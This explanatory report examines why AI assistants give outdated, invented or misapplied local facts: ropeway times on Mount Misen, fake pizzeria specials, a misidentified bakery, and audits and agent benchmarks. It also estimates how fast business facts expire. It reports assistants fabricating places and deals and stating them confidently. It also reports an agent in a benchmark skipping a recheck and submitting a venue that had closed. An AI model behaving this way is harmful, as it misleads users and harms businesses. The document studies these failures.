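# Outdated answers about local businesses and other changeable facts in deployed language models

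## Local facts that expire, and the ways an assistant gets them wrong

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT when a shop closes, what a meal costs, who owns a café and whether it is still in business. Most of these local facts, meaning facts about a particular place or business, eventually change, and an assistant that learned or looked up the old version may keep repeating it. The user then gets an outdated (or stale) answer, one that used to be correct. Assistants also make things up, and users can find it hard to tell an invented answer from an outdated one.

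In 2025 Dana Yao, a Japan travel blogger, and her husband used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike up Mount Misen, a 535-metre peak on an island near Hiroshima. They set off at 15:00, as ChatGPT had advised, and planned to ride the ropeway down. ChatGPT had given 17:30 as the time of the last car, but the ropeway had already closed when they reached the station, Yao told the BBC in *AI is sending people to places that don't exist* (2025), and they were stuck at the top. The trails down are unlit and take an hour and a half to two hours, and Hiroshima Prefecture's *For Your Safety* warns that tourists have died on the mountain. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms, lists the case as *Incident 1635* (2026) and gives the exact date as unknown.

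Neither account settles whether 17:30 was ever the right time, but old timetables nearly do. *A point-by-point guide for climbing Mount Misen from sea level*, a hiking guide from the Ministry of the Environment and local authorities, lists the last car down at 17:30 from March to November, 17:00 in winter and 18:00 on a few holidays, "as of March 31, 2013". The Miyajima Tourist Association's *宮島内の料金表及び時刻表* (2025), a sheet of local fares and times, lists the last car at 16:30 as of 4 April 2025. So 17:30 had been correct for most of the year, but by the spring of 2025 it was an hour too late.

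The 2013 guide also allows two hours for the climb from sea level and about twenty minutes from the summit down to the top station, so a couple leaving at 15:00 would get there at around 17:20. That is ten minutes early on the 2013 timetable and fifty minutes late on the 2025 one. Since ChatGPT's plan works on the old timetable but not the new one, an outdated answer is the most likely explanation. This isn't proof, because 17:30 is an ordinary closing time for a tourist attraction and a model could easily have guessed it.

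### Four errors that look the same

The reason the time was wrong matters to anyone trying to prevent similar errors, even though it made no difference to the couple at the station. This is because an answer about a business can go wrong in at least four ways, and a fix for one may not help with another.

Tuna auctions at Tokyo's Tsukiji Market ended in 2018, but Japan Starts Here (2026), written by a travel planner, reports that AIs have sent visitors there to see them. The planner sells a service that competes with chatbots and so has a motive to collect their mistakes, but this one is easy to check. It is a clear example of an outdated answer, since the claim was once true and many pages written in good faith still support it. To avoid such errors, an assistant needs newer information and some way of noticing that the old information may have expired.

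A fabricated answer was never correct. The BBC reports a case from Peru, where a guide met two tourists on their way to a "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" that does not exist. They had paid nearly $160 to reach a rural road. Newer information would not have helped, since no page of any date describes the place. It helps to require the assistant to have a source for a claim and to give no answer when it finds none.

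Stefanina's, a family pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri, also accused Google of fabrication in August 2025. Customers had started asking for specials they had read about in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows above its search results. Some shouted at the staff. The restaurant posted a notice on Facebook, reproduced in First Alert 4's *Please do not use Google AI to find out our specials* (2025), saying that it would not honour the specials. Eva Gannon, whose family owns the restaurant, told reporters that the offers included a second pizza for $4 and a large pizza for the price of a small one. "We've never offered that special," Gannon said of the $4 pizza in WSB-TV's *Restaurant is fighting fake deals generated by Google AI*.

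The case is less clear than that quotation suggests. Gannon told KTVI (2025) that if the restaurant had ever made such offers, it was ten, twenty or even thirty years ago. Right after denying the $4 deal, Gannon mentioned something the restaurant has only ever done on Wednesdays. If that was the same deal, Google had found a real special but left out the day. If Google instead drew on an offer from the 1990s that is still on an old web page, the answer was outdated. The large-for-small offer seems the most likely to have been invented, though the evidence for that is one owner's memory. The answers are also hard to check afterward because, according to Gannon, the same search run twice brought up completely different responses.

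A third kind of error is confusing two businesses with the same name. In July 2026, a Google AI Overview listed Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, as closing permanently on 31 July, although it had no plans to close. Google had mixed it up with a bakery of the same name in Illinois that was closing, according to a CBC News report cited by PPC Land (2026). Customers emailed, called and came in to ask about it. The owner, Amanda Herrfort, told CTV News that a search for the bakery's name and website had shown nothing about a closure.

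The Illinois notice was recent and, as far as anyone has reported, accurate, so an assistant that always trusted the newest source would still have made this error. Preventing it requires checking a business's identity (the street address, telephone number and province) before attaching a fact to it. Herrfort typed a complaint into Google's AI search box, which returned an apology and a promise to fix the problem. The false claim then disappeared. PPC Land credits the complaint, but a chatbot's apology is poor evidence that anyone at Google received it.

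The last kind of error is a correct fact wrongly applied. Mount Misen provides an example of this too, though it predates ChatGPT. *A Tale of Two Hikers*, a December 2018 blog post by 8 Bit Librarian, describes two hikers who climbed the mountain expecting the last ropeway car down at 17:30, a time they had found on Google. They reached the station at about 17:23, found it locked with 17:00 on the sign, and walked down by the light of their phones. The 2013 timetable listed the last car at 17:30 from March to November and 17:00 in winter, so the hikers had probably found a time that was correct for a different season.

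The hikers needed the condition along with the time, and fresher data would not have helped them if that timetable was still in force. Such conditions are easily dropped. One English leaflet, Directo Japón's *Access to Miyajima*, lists the final departure as 17:30 followed by two asterisks, with the winter time in a note further down. A person or program that copies the time without the asterisks makes the same mistake as the hikers. A Wednesday special or a café's early closing on public holidays can lose its condition in the same way.

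The figure 17:30 therefore seems to have stranded two pairs of hikers on the same mountain for two different reasons. Telling those reasons apart required timetables spanning twelve years, a record most businesses do not leave. The wording of an answer does not help either, because a chatbot states a remembered timetable and an invented one with the same confidence. Slashdot's *What Happens When AI Directs Tourists to Places That Don't Exist?* quotes Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, who told the BBC that a chatbot produces words that make whatever it is telling the user "sound realistic".

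### Weights, retrieval and the knowledge cutoff

An assistant can get its answer about the ropeway in two ways, and how to fix a wrong time depends on which one it used.

The first is parametric knowledge, which is what a language model can recall from its weights without looking anything up. The weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model is good at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, and much of what the text contained ends up stored in them. They hold no separate entry for the ropeway that somebody could open and correct. If the training text included the 2013 guide and a few dozen travel blogs repeating it, "17:30" becomes a likely way to finish a sentence about the last car down. If the text included nothing about a place, the model can still produce a plausible sentence about it, and many fabrications start this way. AFAR's *If You're Using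 AI to Plan Your Travel* says that chatbots "make things up" when material is missing or vague. That is too strong as a rule, since assistants now often admit ignorance or search, but the tendency is real.

A model's weights do not change after training unless the developer trains it again. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. If a model's cutoff is December 2024, its weights cannot contain the fact that a café closed in March 2025.

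A model can't be trusted on everything before its cutoff either. The Tsukiji auctions ended in 2018, and even the first version of ChatGPT, released in 2022, was trained on text written after that. Any chatbot that sent a traveller to Tsukiji for the auctions had very probably been trained on text about the move and gave the old answer anyway. Old text stays in the training data beside the new and often outnumbers it, so in practice a cutoff is much less precise than a single date suggests.

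The other route is retrieval. The assistant turns the user's question into a search, fetches web pages or database records, and gives their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. The answer then depends on the date of the page instead of the training date. A search for the ropeway might bring back the operator's own page, Miyajima Ropeway's *Hours, Fares & Facilities*, with the correct time of 16:30. It might also bring back a French leaflet from the visitor site Visit Miyajima Japan, which lists the last return at 17:30, or the 2013 guide on the same site. A model could copy the time accurately from either of those and still leave the user stranded.

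Neither Yao's account nor the incident record shows whether ChatGPT answered from its weights or searched the web. If it answered from its weights, a search would quite likely have found the operator's page and prevented the mistake. If it searched and found the old guide, it needed to notice the line with the 2013 date, and searching again would not have helped. Both restaurant cases involved AI Overviews, which Google builds on top of its search engine, so the ability to search is clearly not enough to prevent these errors. Google's user guide, as First Alert 4 describes it, includes a warning that the tool can misunderstand the material it searches.

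### What sets local facts apart

Most research on out-of-date models deals with other kinds of facts, such as who holds a national office, what a law provides, or what a medical guideline recommends. A new prime minister is announced on a known day and reported in thousands of articles within hours, whereas businesses change their opening hours separately, often with no announcement and little coverage.

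There are far more of these local facts. The ropeway's page alone lists fourteen fares, including discounts for children, groups, pensioners and disabled passengers, and the 2013 guide had four sets of hours for different parts of the year. The tourist association's sheet also covers the shrine, the temples, the aquarium, the museum, the ferries and the taxis, all on one small island, and any of those entries can change without the others.

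Each fact also has very little written about it. Bassett (2023), in *AI can help you plan your next trip*, noted that chatbots are more likely to make things up when a place is small or remote. Google gave a similar explanation for the Anna Mae's mistake, telling reporters that problems can arise when the web lacks high-quality information on a topic. The bakery had a website and a Facebook page, but a business that is staying open has no reason to publish a notice saying so. The only recent text that put the name Anna Mae's next to the word "closing" may well have been the one from Illinois.

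At some point between 2013 and 2025, the ropeway moved its last car forward by an hour (half an hour in winter). The old and new timetables show the change but not its date. The adult return fare also rose, from 1,800 yen in the undated English leaflet to 2,000 yen. Changes like these rarely make the news, and the old leaflets stay online. An assistant can learn of a new prime minister from the volume of coverage, but it has no similar signal that a ropeway's timetable or fare has changed.

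Often only the business knows the current facts. At 7:52 on the morning of 29 July 2026, Miyajima Ropeway's front page, *Where sky and sea become ONE* (2026), showed normal service, a shuttle bus out of action for an inspection, and a warning that wind, thunder or a power cut could stop the cars. No page written the day before could have confirmed whether the ropeway was running. The owners were also the final authority on Stefanina's specials and the future of Anna Mae's, and the technology analyst CTV News consulted suggested phoning the business.

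It is hard to measure how often assistants get local facts wrong. A researcher can check a model's answers about prime ministers against an encyclopaedia in an afternoon. Somebody has to ring a thousand cafés to check their closing times, and some will have changed their hours before the study is published. That probably explains why so much of the research uses office-holders instead. Its findings should apply fairly well to how models end up with outdated facts, but much less well to how often a local answer is out of date.

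## How often deployed assistants give outdated local information

One local fact that researchers can check without telephoning is whether a business still exists. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, listed every café, restaurant and bar that Google's business database showed in two tourist areas of Bali, then compared the list with the venues that AI assistants recommended there. Of 12,439 mentions of a venue, 93 were recommendations of places that had closed permanently, and 10 were of a place that had probably never existed.

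### A census of Bali's cafés

The list covers 4,776 venues in and around Canggu and Ubud. Google returns at most twenty places per search, so whenever a search returned exactly twenty, Pitenin's program split the area into four smaller ones and searched again, down to a radius of 130 metres. Pitenin also looked up about 220 names that the assistants had produced, which added hotel restaurants and other venues that Google lists under a different type.

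The assistants were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search. They received 96 queries written as if by eight kinds of customer, such as a remote worker who wants a quiet café with good wifi, or a couple on their anniversary. Each query went to each assistant between three and ten times over seven days, which produced 2,208 responses. The repetition mattered because when an assistant answered the same query twice, only 22% to 45% of the venues in either answer appeared in both, depending on the assistant.

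The 93 recommendations of closed venues make up 0.75% of mentions, or about one in 134. A typical answer names five or six venues, so the chance that an answer includes a closed one is higher, reaching 4.2% if no answer contained two. Only 14 businesses account for all 93 recommendations, so the assistants recommended each one between six and seven times on average.

Norly, which funded and ran the study, sells hospitality businesses tools for managing reviews and appearing in AI answers. Its main finding, that the assistants never recommended 85.6% of the venues, helps promote those tools. Pitenin discloses this commercial interest, published the analysis plan before the main data collection, and reports some results that do not suit the company. For example, a listing in the business directory Foursquare, which many in the industry believe makes a venue visible to AI, showed no benefit.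 The count of closed venues is easier to trust because it has less obvious commercial value, though an independent replication would help.

### Why "unmatched" does not mean "invented"

A café's reviews, photographs and places on "best of Ubud" lists stay online after it closes, so a checker who searches for its name will find plenty of evidence that it is real. Pitenin argues that an audit using a sample of venues would have counted most of the 93 recommendations as successes.

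A sample is also less useful for spotting errors. If a researcher lists only 200 of Ubud's venues, a recommended name's absence from the list isn't evidence of a mistake, because most real venues are missing too. With a complete list, a missing name is a clue that something may be wrong with the name, the location or the business, and someone can check which.

In Bali, 2,452 mentions (19.7%) had no match at first. Pitenin then checked the names against the web one by one.

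| What the unmatched name turned out to be | Mentions | Share of all 12,439 mentions |
|---|---|---|
| A listed venue under another name | 941 | 7.6% |
| A permanently closed venue | 93 | 0.75% |
| A real venue outside the two areas | about 59 | 0.5% |
| A probable invention | 10 | 0.08% |
| Unresolved | about 1,339 | 10.8% |

(The approximate counts come from rounded percentages, so the rows do not quite add up to 2,452.)

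The largest group of unmatched names that Pitenin could explain consists of old names, nicknames or different spellings that the assistants had used for real, listed venues. Counting every unmatched name as a fabrication would have given a rate of 19.7%, about 250 times the 0.08% that Pitenin reports.

The unresolved group is a bigger problem for Pitenin's conclusion that the practical failure is "staleness, not fabrication". The 93 closures outnumber the 10 inventions by about nine to one, but together they make up only 4% of the unmatched mentions, and the unresolved group is fourteen times the size of the closed one. Pitenin called a name invented only on strong evidence, so the unresolved names could easily include more inventions, along with more closures and some street stalls that have no listing. If every unresolved name were an invention, the fabrication rate would be about 11%.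 If every one were a closed business, the outdated rate would be about 11.5%. Neither extreme is likely, but the data can't rule out that fabrication is the more common error.

The 93 is also a minimum for two other reasons. Google supplied the list, so a café that had shut but that Google still showed as open would have counted as a good recommendation. The matching program also makes mistakes. A check of 100 mentions put its accuracy at 98% to 99%, which implies about 110 to 220 wrong matches among the nearly 11,000 matched mentions, more than the number of closures the audit found. Some of those errors could be closed cafés matched to open ones with similar names.

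Matching errors can create a false result. In an early version of the analysis, a Foursquare listing seemed to make a venue considerably more likely to appear in an answer. The effect disappeared when Pitenin fixed the matching, because the program had failed most often on venues that Foursquare did not list.

### Five American cities

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They made nearly a million queries on behalf of 320 imaginary customers who differed in age, sex, income and whether they lived nearby. In about half of the queries, the models had to name restaurants unaided, and 31.1% of the names they produced matched no real venue, a figure that looks incompatible with Bali's.

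Newer models did better. The rate was 24.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, compared with 35.2% for the much older GPT-4o-mini. For Google's models, it was 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 31.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The lowest of these rates is still nearly 300 times Bali's 0.08%.

Much of the gap arises because Chen and colleagues count every name their program could not match as a hallucination. By that rule, the Bali rate would have been 19.7%, not far below the rates for the two newer models.

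The two audits also count differently. The Bali figures count every mention, while Chen and colleagues count each distinct name once per neighbourhood. Models tend to repeat well-known restaurants, so counting distinct names gives more weight to obscure and invented ones. This could make a large difference in Bali, where the assistants mentioned 749 venues that were on the list. If half of the unresolved mentions were of names that came up only once, there would be about 670 unmatched names, or 47% of all distinct names. The study's published fabrication rate, which is based on mentions, is below 0.1%.

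The American matching rule also uses less information, because the prompt asked only for names and there is no address to check. It accepts a match if software scores the two names at least 0.9 for similarity (identical names score 1) and the real venue is within about 10 km of the middle of the neighbourhood. A real restaurant can fail this test if the model uses its nickname, and an invented one can pass if its name is common enough. Pitenin's program compared spellings after removing generic words and place names, and a further pass added 142 variants that the web checks had confirmed.

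Some of the American names are surely inventions, though. The models had no web search in the main test, and the prompt required exactly ten names and no other text, so a model with only four good suggestions still had to give ten. The share of unmatched names was also higher in neighbourhoods with fewer restaurant visits and fewer Yelp reviews, where models would have had less text to learn from. A plausible reading of the two audits is that models invent restaurants fairly often when they have to fill a list from memory, and much less often when they can search.

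The American test of search seems to contradict this. Web search significantly lowered GPT-6 Luna's unmatched rate in only two of the five cities, and Chen and colleagues did not test it on the other models. But their main venue list dates from 2024, so any newer restaurants that search found would have counted against the model, which could have hidden some of the improvement. Poor search results for little-known neighbourhoods are another possible explanation.

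The age of the list also makes this audit almost useless for measuring outdated answers. A restaurant that closed in 2025 still counts as real, and one that opened that year counts as a hallucination. Chen and colleagues addressed the new openings by adding Yelp listings from April 2026, and found that the same neighbourhoods had the worst results (a correlation of 0.986). But adding listings can't identify restaurants that have closed.

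In the other half of the queries, the models had to choose from 100 real venues, and the unmatched rate fell to zero. Providing a list effectively stops models from inventing venues. But the list came from the same 2024 data, so a model could have recommended a restaurant that had since closed and still received full marks.

### Wrong answers from current facts

Assistants would still give wrong answers even if their records were up to date. Two benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps and call search tools, in closed worlds where the records are correct by definition.

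*LocalSearchBench* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 1.35 million merchant records in nine Chinese cities. Most of its authors work at Meituan, a Chinese local-services platform. An AI model filled in missing details and rewrote identifying ones, so many of the businesses are partly fictional and the right answer is whatever the database contains. Each of the 900 tasks requires several look-ups, such as finding a venue and then a second one that depends on the first.

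The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, got 35.6% of the tasks right with both the merchant database and web search, 27.0% with the database alone, and 9.8% without tools. Three experts reviewed 580 of its failures. The most common cause, at 38.6%, was poor use of the tools, such as searching the web for something that was in the merchant database. In 30.9% the agent had no plan for the sequence of look-ups, and in 18.8% irrelevant search results got in the way. In the remaining 11.7%, the agent's search query left out one of the user's conditions. A similar mistake stranded the hikers who had the right ropeway time for the wrong season. All the models tested date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

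*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in simulated versions of six cities. The best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded in 27.8% of the tasks in which nothing changed.

An assistant can report correct opening hours and still recommend a store that does not meet the user's requirements. In one case, a user asked for a three-day London itinerary that included a department store that had a café and opened by 09:00. Claude Opus 5 looked up Selfridges twice, and both times the record gave Tuesday's hours as 10:00 to 22:00. The final itinerary still included Selfridges and mentioned the 10:00 opening. Nothing was outdated or invented, but the store opened an hour too late for the user.

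The low scores partly reflect strict marking. In another task, a user in Tokyo insisted on a gluten-free dinner, and Claude Opus 5 recommended a hotel without confirming that it served one. That was a mistake, but the benchmark's accepted answer was a hotel whose record also lacked explicit gluten-free information. The benchmark is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often a user would receive a bad answer.

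Zhou and colleagues' most relevant result for outdated answers comes from 149 tasks that they ran twice, once in a fixed world and once in a world that changed while the agent was working. Average success fell from 19.1% to 5.7%, and to 4.0% when unrelated changes were happening as well. The marking was harsh, because the agent had to copy the text of each relevant notice word for word. Most of the changes were new requirements from the user, such as a different budget, rather than changes at a business.

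The agents made between 72% and 95% of their look-ups, depending on the model, in the first third of the time available. In one case, Claude Opus 5 was arranging a dinner for eight and checked a restaurant called The Buttery at 11:14 on the simulated clock. The restaurant closed for a private function at 11:22, but the agent moved the clock forward to 12:30 and submitted The Buttery without checking again. The record was correct when the agent retrieved it, but it had been outdated for about an hour by the time the user received the answer.

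Three of the models also ran on a version of the test that notified them of every relevant change. They averaged 21.9% in the fixed world, 16.3% when they were notified of changes, and 7.2% when they had to find the changes themselves. So failing to check again lowered their average more (9.1 points) than failing to use the updates they received (5.6 points).

### Voting rules as a stand-in

Of the topics that several groups have tested on deployed assistants, voting is the closest to local facts. Deadlines, identification rules and polling places differ by state or county and change between elections. Unlike a café's hours, they also have official answers that researchers can look up.

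de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states to six models in June 2026, with web search available. Their study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, is especially useful here because it separates outdated answers from other errors. In English, 6% of answers gave an old rule or a past election's details as current, another 6% were wrong in some other way, and 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed.

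The rate varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated answers 20% of the time, accounting for about 30 of the roughly 54 outdated answers in the English test. The other five models together gave them about 3% of the time. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each model each question only once, so these figures are rough. They also chose the states partly because their rules had changed recently, so the 6% average is too high as an estimate for the whole country.

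A later test found a similar error rate. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14% of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. The 14% includes both wrong and outdated answers, so the share that was outdated could be anywhere below that.

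In *AI and Elections* (2026), States United found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in autumn 2025, and none in either a few months later. The second round covered three states instead of six, which may explain some of the improvement.

Answers with no errors could still be out of date, however. When States United asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, 88.9% of the answers left out at least one declared candidate. Arizona, where candidates were still filing, had the worst results. A test that looks only for false statements will miss these omissions, because every name in an outdated list can be correct. A list of the cafés on a street could become outdated in the same way when a new one opens.

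These rates probably overstate how reliable the assistants are on local businesses. Election offices publish their rules on official websites, and developers take extra care with the subject. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a partnership with Democracy Works, a US voting organisation, to show polling locations and other logistics in ChatGPT, whereas a pizzeria has no such arrangement. On the other hand, de la Fuente and colleagues favoured states where the rules had recently changed or might soon change, and questions about a large restaurant with a well-kept website may be easier for an assistant to answer than questions about a county's rules on postal ballots.

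### Hours, prices and owners

None of these studies measured how often assistants get a real business's opening hours, prices or owner wrong. In one of the Bali queries, a group of friends wanted to know what was still open at 11 p.m., but the audit checked only whether the recommended places existed. The five-city prompts requested only names. The two agent benchmarks include hours and prices, but their records are frozen or partly fictional, so they can't show how often an assistant's information is out of date.

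Pitenin mentions several benchmarks from companies that sell AI-visibility tools, in which 75% to 83% of restaurants never appeared in an assistant's answers. These figures are at best a starting point for investigation, since each covers a single assistant and comes from a company with something to sell. They also measure whether a restaurant appears, not whether its details are right. Academic research mostly doesn't address accuracy either. According to Pitenin, two recent reviews found that research on AI in hospitality examines whether travellers use these tools, not what the tools tell them.

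The closure rate from Bali is a poor substitute for the missing figures because it covers only the 689 venues, out of 4,776, that the assistants recommended. A user who asks when a particular café closes may be asking about one of the other 4,087, which tend to have fewer reviews and are less likely to have a website. The assistant might do worse on these because there is less information to find, or better because a search for a café by name is more likely to turn up a closing notice than a search for the best coffee in Ubud.

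Checking opening hours would take far more work than checking for closures. A week of hours for the 4,776 Bali venues is more than 33,000 daily entries, not counting public holidays. Google's listings could not be used to check the answers, because a listing may be out of date in the same way as the assistant that relies on it.

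## How fast hours, prices, owners and businesses change

We can estimate how quickly a list of cafés in Ubud goes out of date without calling each one, because statistical agencies record how often businesses close and economists have measured how often prices change. Changes in opening hours and ownership are harder to estimate because hardly anyone has counted them.

### A constant change rate

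The simplest model of expiry assumes that a fact that is still true is equally likely to change in any week, however long it has lasted. The change rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the fact stops being true. If we divide a period of length t into n short stretches, the fact survives each stretch with a probability of about 1 − λt/n, and all n of them with a probability of about (1 − λt/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches e^(−λt), the probability that the fact is still true after time t. The half-life, the time after which half of such facts have changed, is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

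If 8% of businesses close each year, the continuous closure rate λ satisfies e^(−λ) = 0.92, so λ is about 0.083 a year. This is slightly above 0.08 because the closures come from a shrinking pool. If a model's information about a town is 18 months old, about 88% of the businesses open at that time are still open (e^(−0.083 × 1.5) ≈ 0.88). Half of them will have closed after 8.3 years.

An annual closure rate of 8% is a reasonable starting point. The US Small Business Administration estimates that 7% to 9% of businesses close each year, according to *The Importance of Reliable, Accurate, and Timely Open and Close Metadata* (Bonack, 2022), a blog post for the place-data vendor SafeGraph.

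A listing usually contains several facts, and it is fully correct only if all of them are. If the facts change independently, the probabilities that each is still correct multiply, which is the same as adding their rates of change. No good figure exists for how many businesses change their opening hours in an ordinary year, so this example assumes 20%, which gives a λ of 0.223. After 18 months, about 72% of the remembered hours would still be right, and the share of businesses that are both open and keeping the same hours would be 0.88 × 0.72, or 63%. The half-life of the pair is 2.3 years, shorter than that of either fact alone. The 63% would be 75% if only 10% of businesses changed their hours each year, and 52% if 30% did.

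### Closures

Official US closure figures are higher than 8%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), between 3.0% and 3.3% of private-sector establishments closed permanently in each quarter of the year to June 2025. At that rate, about 12% would close in a year, and 82% of the businesses a model learned about in training would still be open after 18 months.

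That is probably too high for shops and cafés. The bureau counts an establishment as dead once it has gone a year without employees, so a café whose owner lets the last waiter go and works alone counts as a closure. The total also includes consultancies, building firms and other businesses that few people ask a chatbot to find. Shops and restaurants last somewhat longer than average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 34.7% of all establishments that opened in the year to March 2013 were still operating ten years later, compared with 41.7% of those in retail and 38.2% of those in accommodation and food.

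Most businesses that close are small. The 310,000 establishments that died in the second quarter of 2025 had about three jobs each, and they made up 3.3% of establishments but only 0.7% of employment. This may partly explain why closed venues were only 0.75% of the assistants' recommendations in Bali, although a list 18 months old should contain about 12%. The well-known places that assistants favour are probably less likely to close, and the assistants could search the web, so the Bali result isn't a test of the closure rate.

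*Only the Bad Die Young* (Luo and Stark, 2014) found that 17% of independent full-service restaurants in eight western US states fail in their first year, far fewer than the nine out of ten claimed in a 2003 television advertisement. The study used government records of 81,000 restaurants and found a median lifespan of 4.5 years, which at a constant rate means that about 14% close each year. The median was 3.75 years for limited-service restaurants (where customers typically order at a counter) and 10.75 years for doctors' offices. More than half of dental practices were still open after 19.5 years, when the data ended. An assistant that applied the restaurant closure rate to every business would therefore be far too cautious about saying that a dental practice is still open.

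These lifetimes run from opening day, so they describe new restaurants better than they describe the mix of old and new restaurants on a typical street. They also come from one region between 1992 and 2011.

Closure rates may differ a lot between cities, though the evidence is weak. In *The Role of Urban Mobility in Retail Business Survival*, D'Silva, Jayarajah and colleagues (2018) inferred closures in ten cities from a collapse in the number of people checking in on Foursquare. Over the second half of 2013, the share of established venues that seemed to have closed was 2.8% in London, 8.5% in New York and 23.7% in Singapore. But only about half of Singapore's supposedly closed restaurants stopped receiving photographs and tips within two years, so many had probably lost their Foursquare users without closing.

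### Prices

A model's information about prices goes out of date much sooner than its information about which businesses exist. *Five Facts about Prices* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2008) used the records behind the US consumer price index, for which government staff repeatedly note the price of the same item in the same shop. Between 1998 and 2005, the typical price had an 8.7% chance of changing in any month, excluding temporary sales. The chance was 6.1% for services other than travel, probably the closest category to haircuts and museum tickets.

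Nakamura and Steinsson turned these figures into durations with the same constant-rate model. A 6.1% monthly chance of a price change gives a λ of 0.063 a month, and the average duration is 1/λ, or about 16 months. The half-life is shorter, at 11 months, because a few long-lasting prices pull up the average. After 18 months, 32% of service prices would be unchanged.

Adding one such price to the earlier listing reduces the share of listings that are fully correct after 18 months from 63% to 20%, and shortens the half-life to about eight months. The guess about opening hours now matters much less, since changing it to 10% or 30% a year moves the 20% only to 24% or 17%. A menu has dozens of prices, though a café that reprints its menu will often change many of them together.

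The rate at which prices change also varies over time. *Post-Pandemic Price Flexibility in the U.S.* (Montag and Villar, 2026) extended the same records to August 2024. The monthly chance that a typical price changed was about 10% before the pandemic, just over 20% in early 2022 when inflation was high, and about 13% in 2024. The corresponding half-lives are six and a half months, about three months, and five months. These figures cover goods as well as services, so they are comparable to the earlier 8.7%, not the 6.1%.

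An outdated price does less damage than an outdated closing time. Montag and Villar found that the average price change was around 10%, up or down. A visitor who expects to pay $20 and finds the ticket costs $22 can still go in.

### Hours and owners

The closest thing to a measure of how often opening hours change comes from the pandemic. Datassential, a food research firm, compared the hours of hundreds of thousands of US restaurants in October 2019 and October 2022. Nearly 59% had cut their hours (Botros, 2022, *You're not just imagining that it's harder to get a reservation*, Fortune). The share open after 21:15 on a Wednesday fell from 61.5% to 45.6%.

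The 59% works out at 26% a year if spread evenly over three years. It is a poor guide to a normal year, because labour shortages and rising food costs had forced many restaurants to cut back. It also leaves out restaurants that extended their hours or moved them to different times of day without changing the total. The 20% in the worked example is a guess informed by this figure, and the true rate could easily be half that.

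Changes of ownership are even less well documented, partly because researchers who study closures deliberately exclude them. When a business is sold, the Bureau of Labor Statistics tries to link the old and new records so that the sale is not counted as a business death. Luo and Stark stopped following a restaurant at the date of a sale, without counting it as a failure. Both choices make sense for measuring closures, but the published rates therefore don't measure how often a café gets a new owner.

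### Two surveys of the same streets

Businesses often change their names when they are sold. *Mapping Local POIs Part 3* (alan_gr, 2024) describes how a volunteer for OpenStreetMap, a free world map that anyone can edit, spent about two months in 2024 checking the shops, cafés, offices and other places in four adjoining neighbourhoods of Málaga, Spain. Of the 267 places on the map in mid-August, 209 (78%) needed no major change by late October. Of the rest, 16 had gone, 28 had become a different kind of place, and 14 had a new name.

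Only a few businesses really opened, closed or changed hands while alan_gr was checking. Most of the edits corrected a map that had been wrong for some time, so the 22% measures how out of date the map was, not how fast the neighbourhood was changing. Treating it as two months of real change would wrongly imply that more than three-quarters of the places change in a year. Counting the places nobody had mapped, only 53% of the final list had been correct at the start.

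To estimate the real rate of change, alan_gr (2024), in *Mapping Local POIs Part 4*, went back to the 237 places that were on the map in August 2019. Five years later, 135 of them (57%) still had the same use and name. That is a change of about 11% a year, so a map would reach the 22% error found in the first comparison about two years after its last check.

Of the rest, 42 had gone, 38 had changed use and 22 had changed name. The first two groups together come to about 8% a year, the same as in the worked example, and the name changes come to about 2% a year. Alan_gr says that name changes usually reflect a new owner or a major rebranding, so they are a rough clue to changes of ownership, but they miss sales in which the buyer kept the old name.

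Alan_gr suspects that the true rate is higher than 11%, because some premises changed more than once in the five years. Repeat changes matter for a mapper, who has to make every edit, but not for an assistant whose information dates from 2019, because its answer is already wrong after the first change. A more relevant problem is that volunteers had added most of the places in 2017 and 2018. Some may have closed before the five years began, which would make the estimate too high.

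The table applies the constant-rate model to all these figures.

| Fact | Chance of change | Half-life | Still true after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business is open (worked example) | 8% a year | 8.3 years | 88% |
| Business is open (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 12% a year | 5.3 years | 82% |
| New independent restaurant is open (Luo and Stark) | 14% a year | 4.5 years | 79% |
| Place has the same use and name (alan_gr) | 11% a year | 6.2 years | 84% |
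| Opening hours (assumption) | 20% a year | 3.1 years | 72% |
| Owner | No good figure | Unknown | Unknown |
| Price of a service, 1998–2005 (Nakamura and Steinsson) | 6.1% a month | 11 months | 32% |
| Typical price, 2024 (Montag and Villar) | 13% a month | 5 months | 8% |

Rates like these also determine how often a search index needs refreshing. Apart from Málaga, they all come from the United States.

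### Where the constant rate fails

New businesses close more often than old ones. In the group that opened in the year to March 2013, 20.4% closed in the first year, about 13% of the survivors closed in the second, and about 8% of the remaining businesses closed in the tenth. Assuming a constant closure rate therefore leads to large errors over long periods. Half of the small service businesses in Luo and Stark's data closed within about four years. At a constant rate, 7% would still be open after fifteen years, but 21% actually were.

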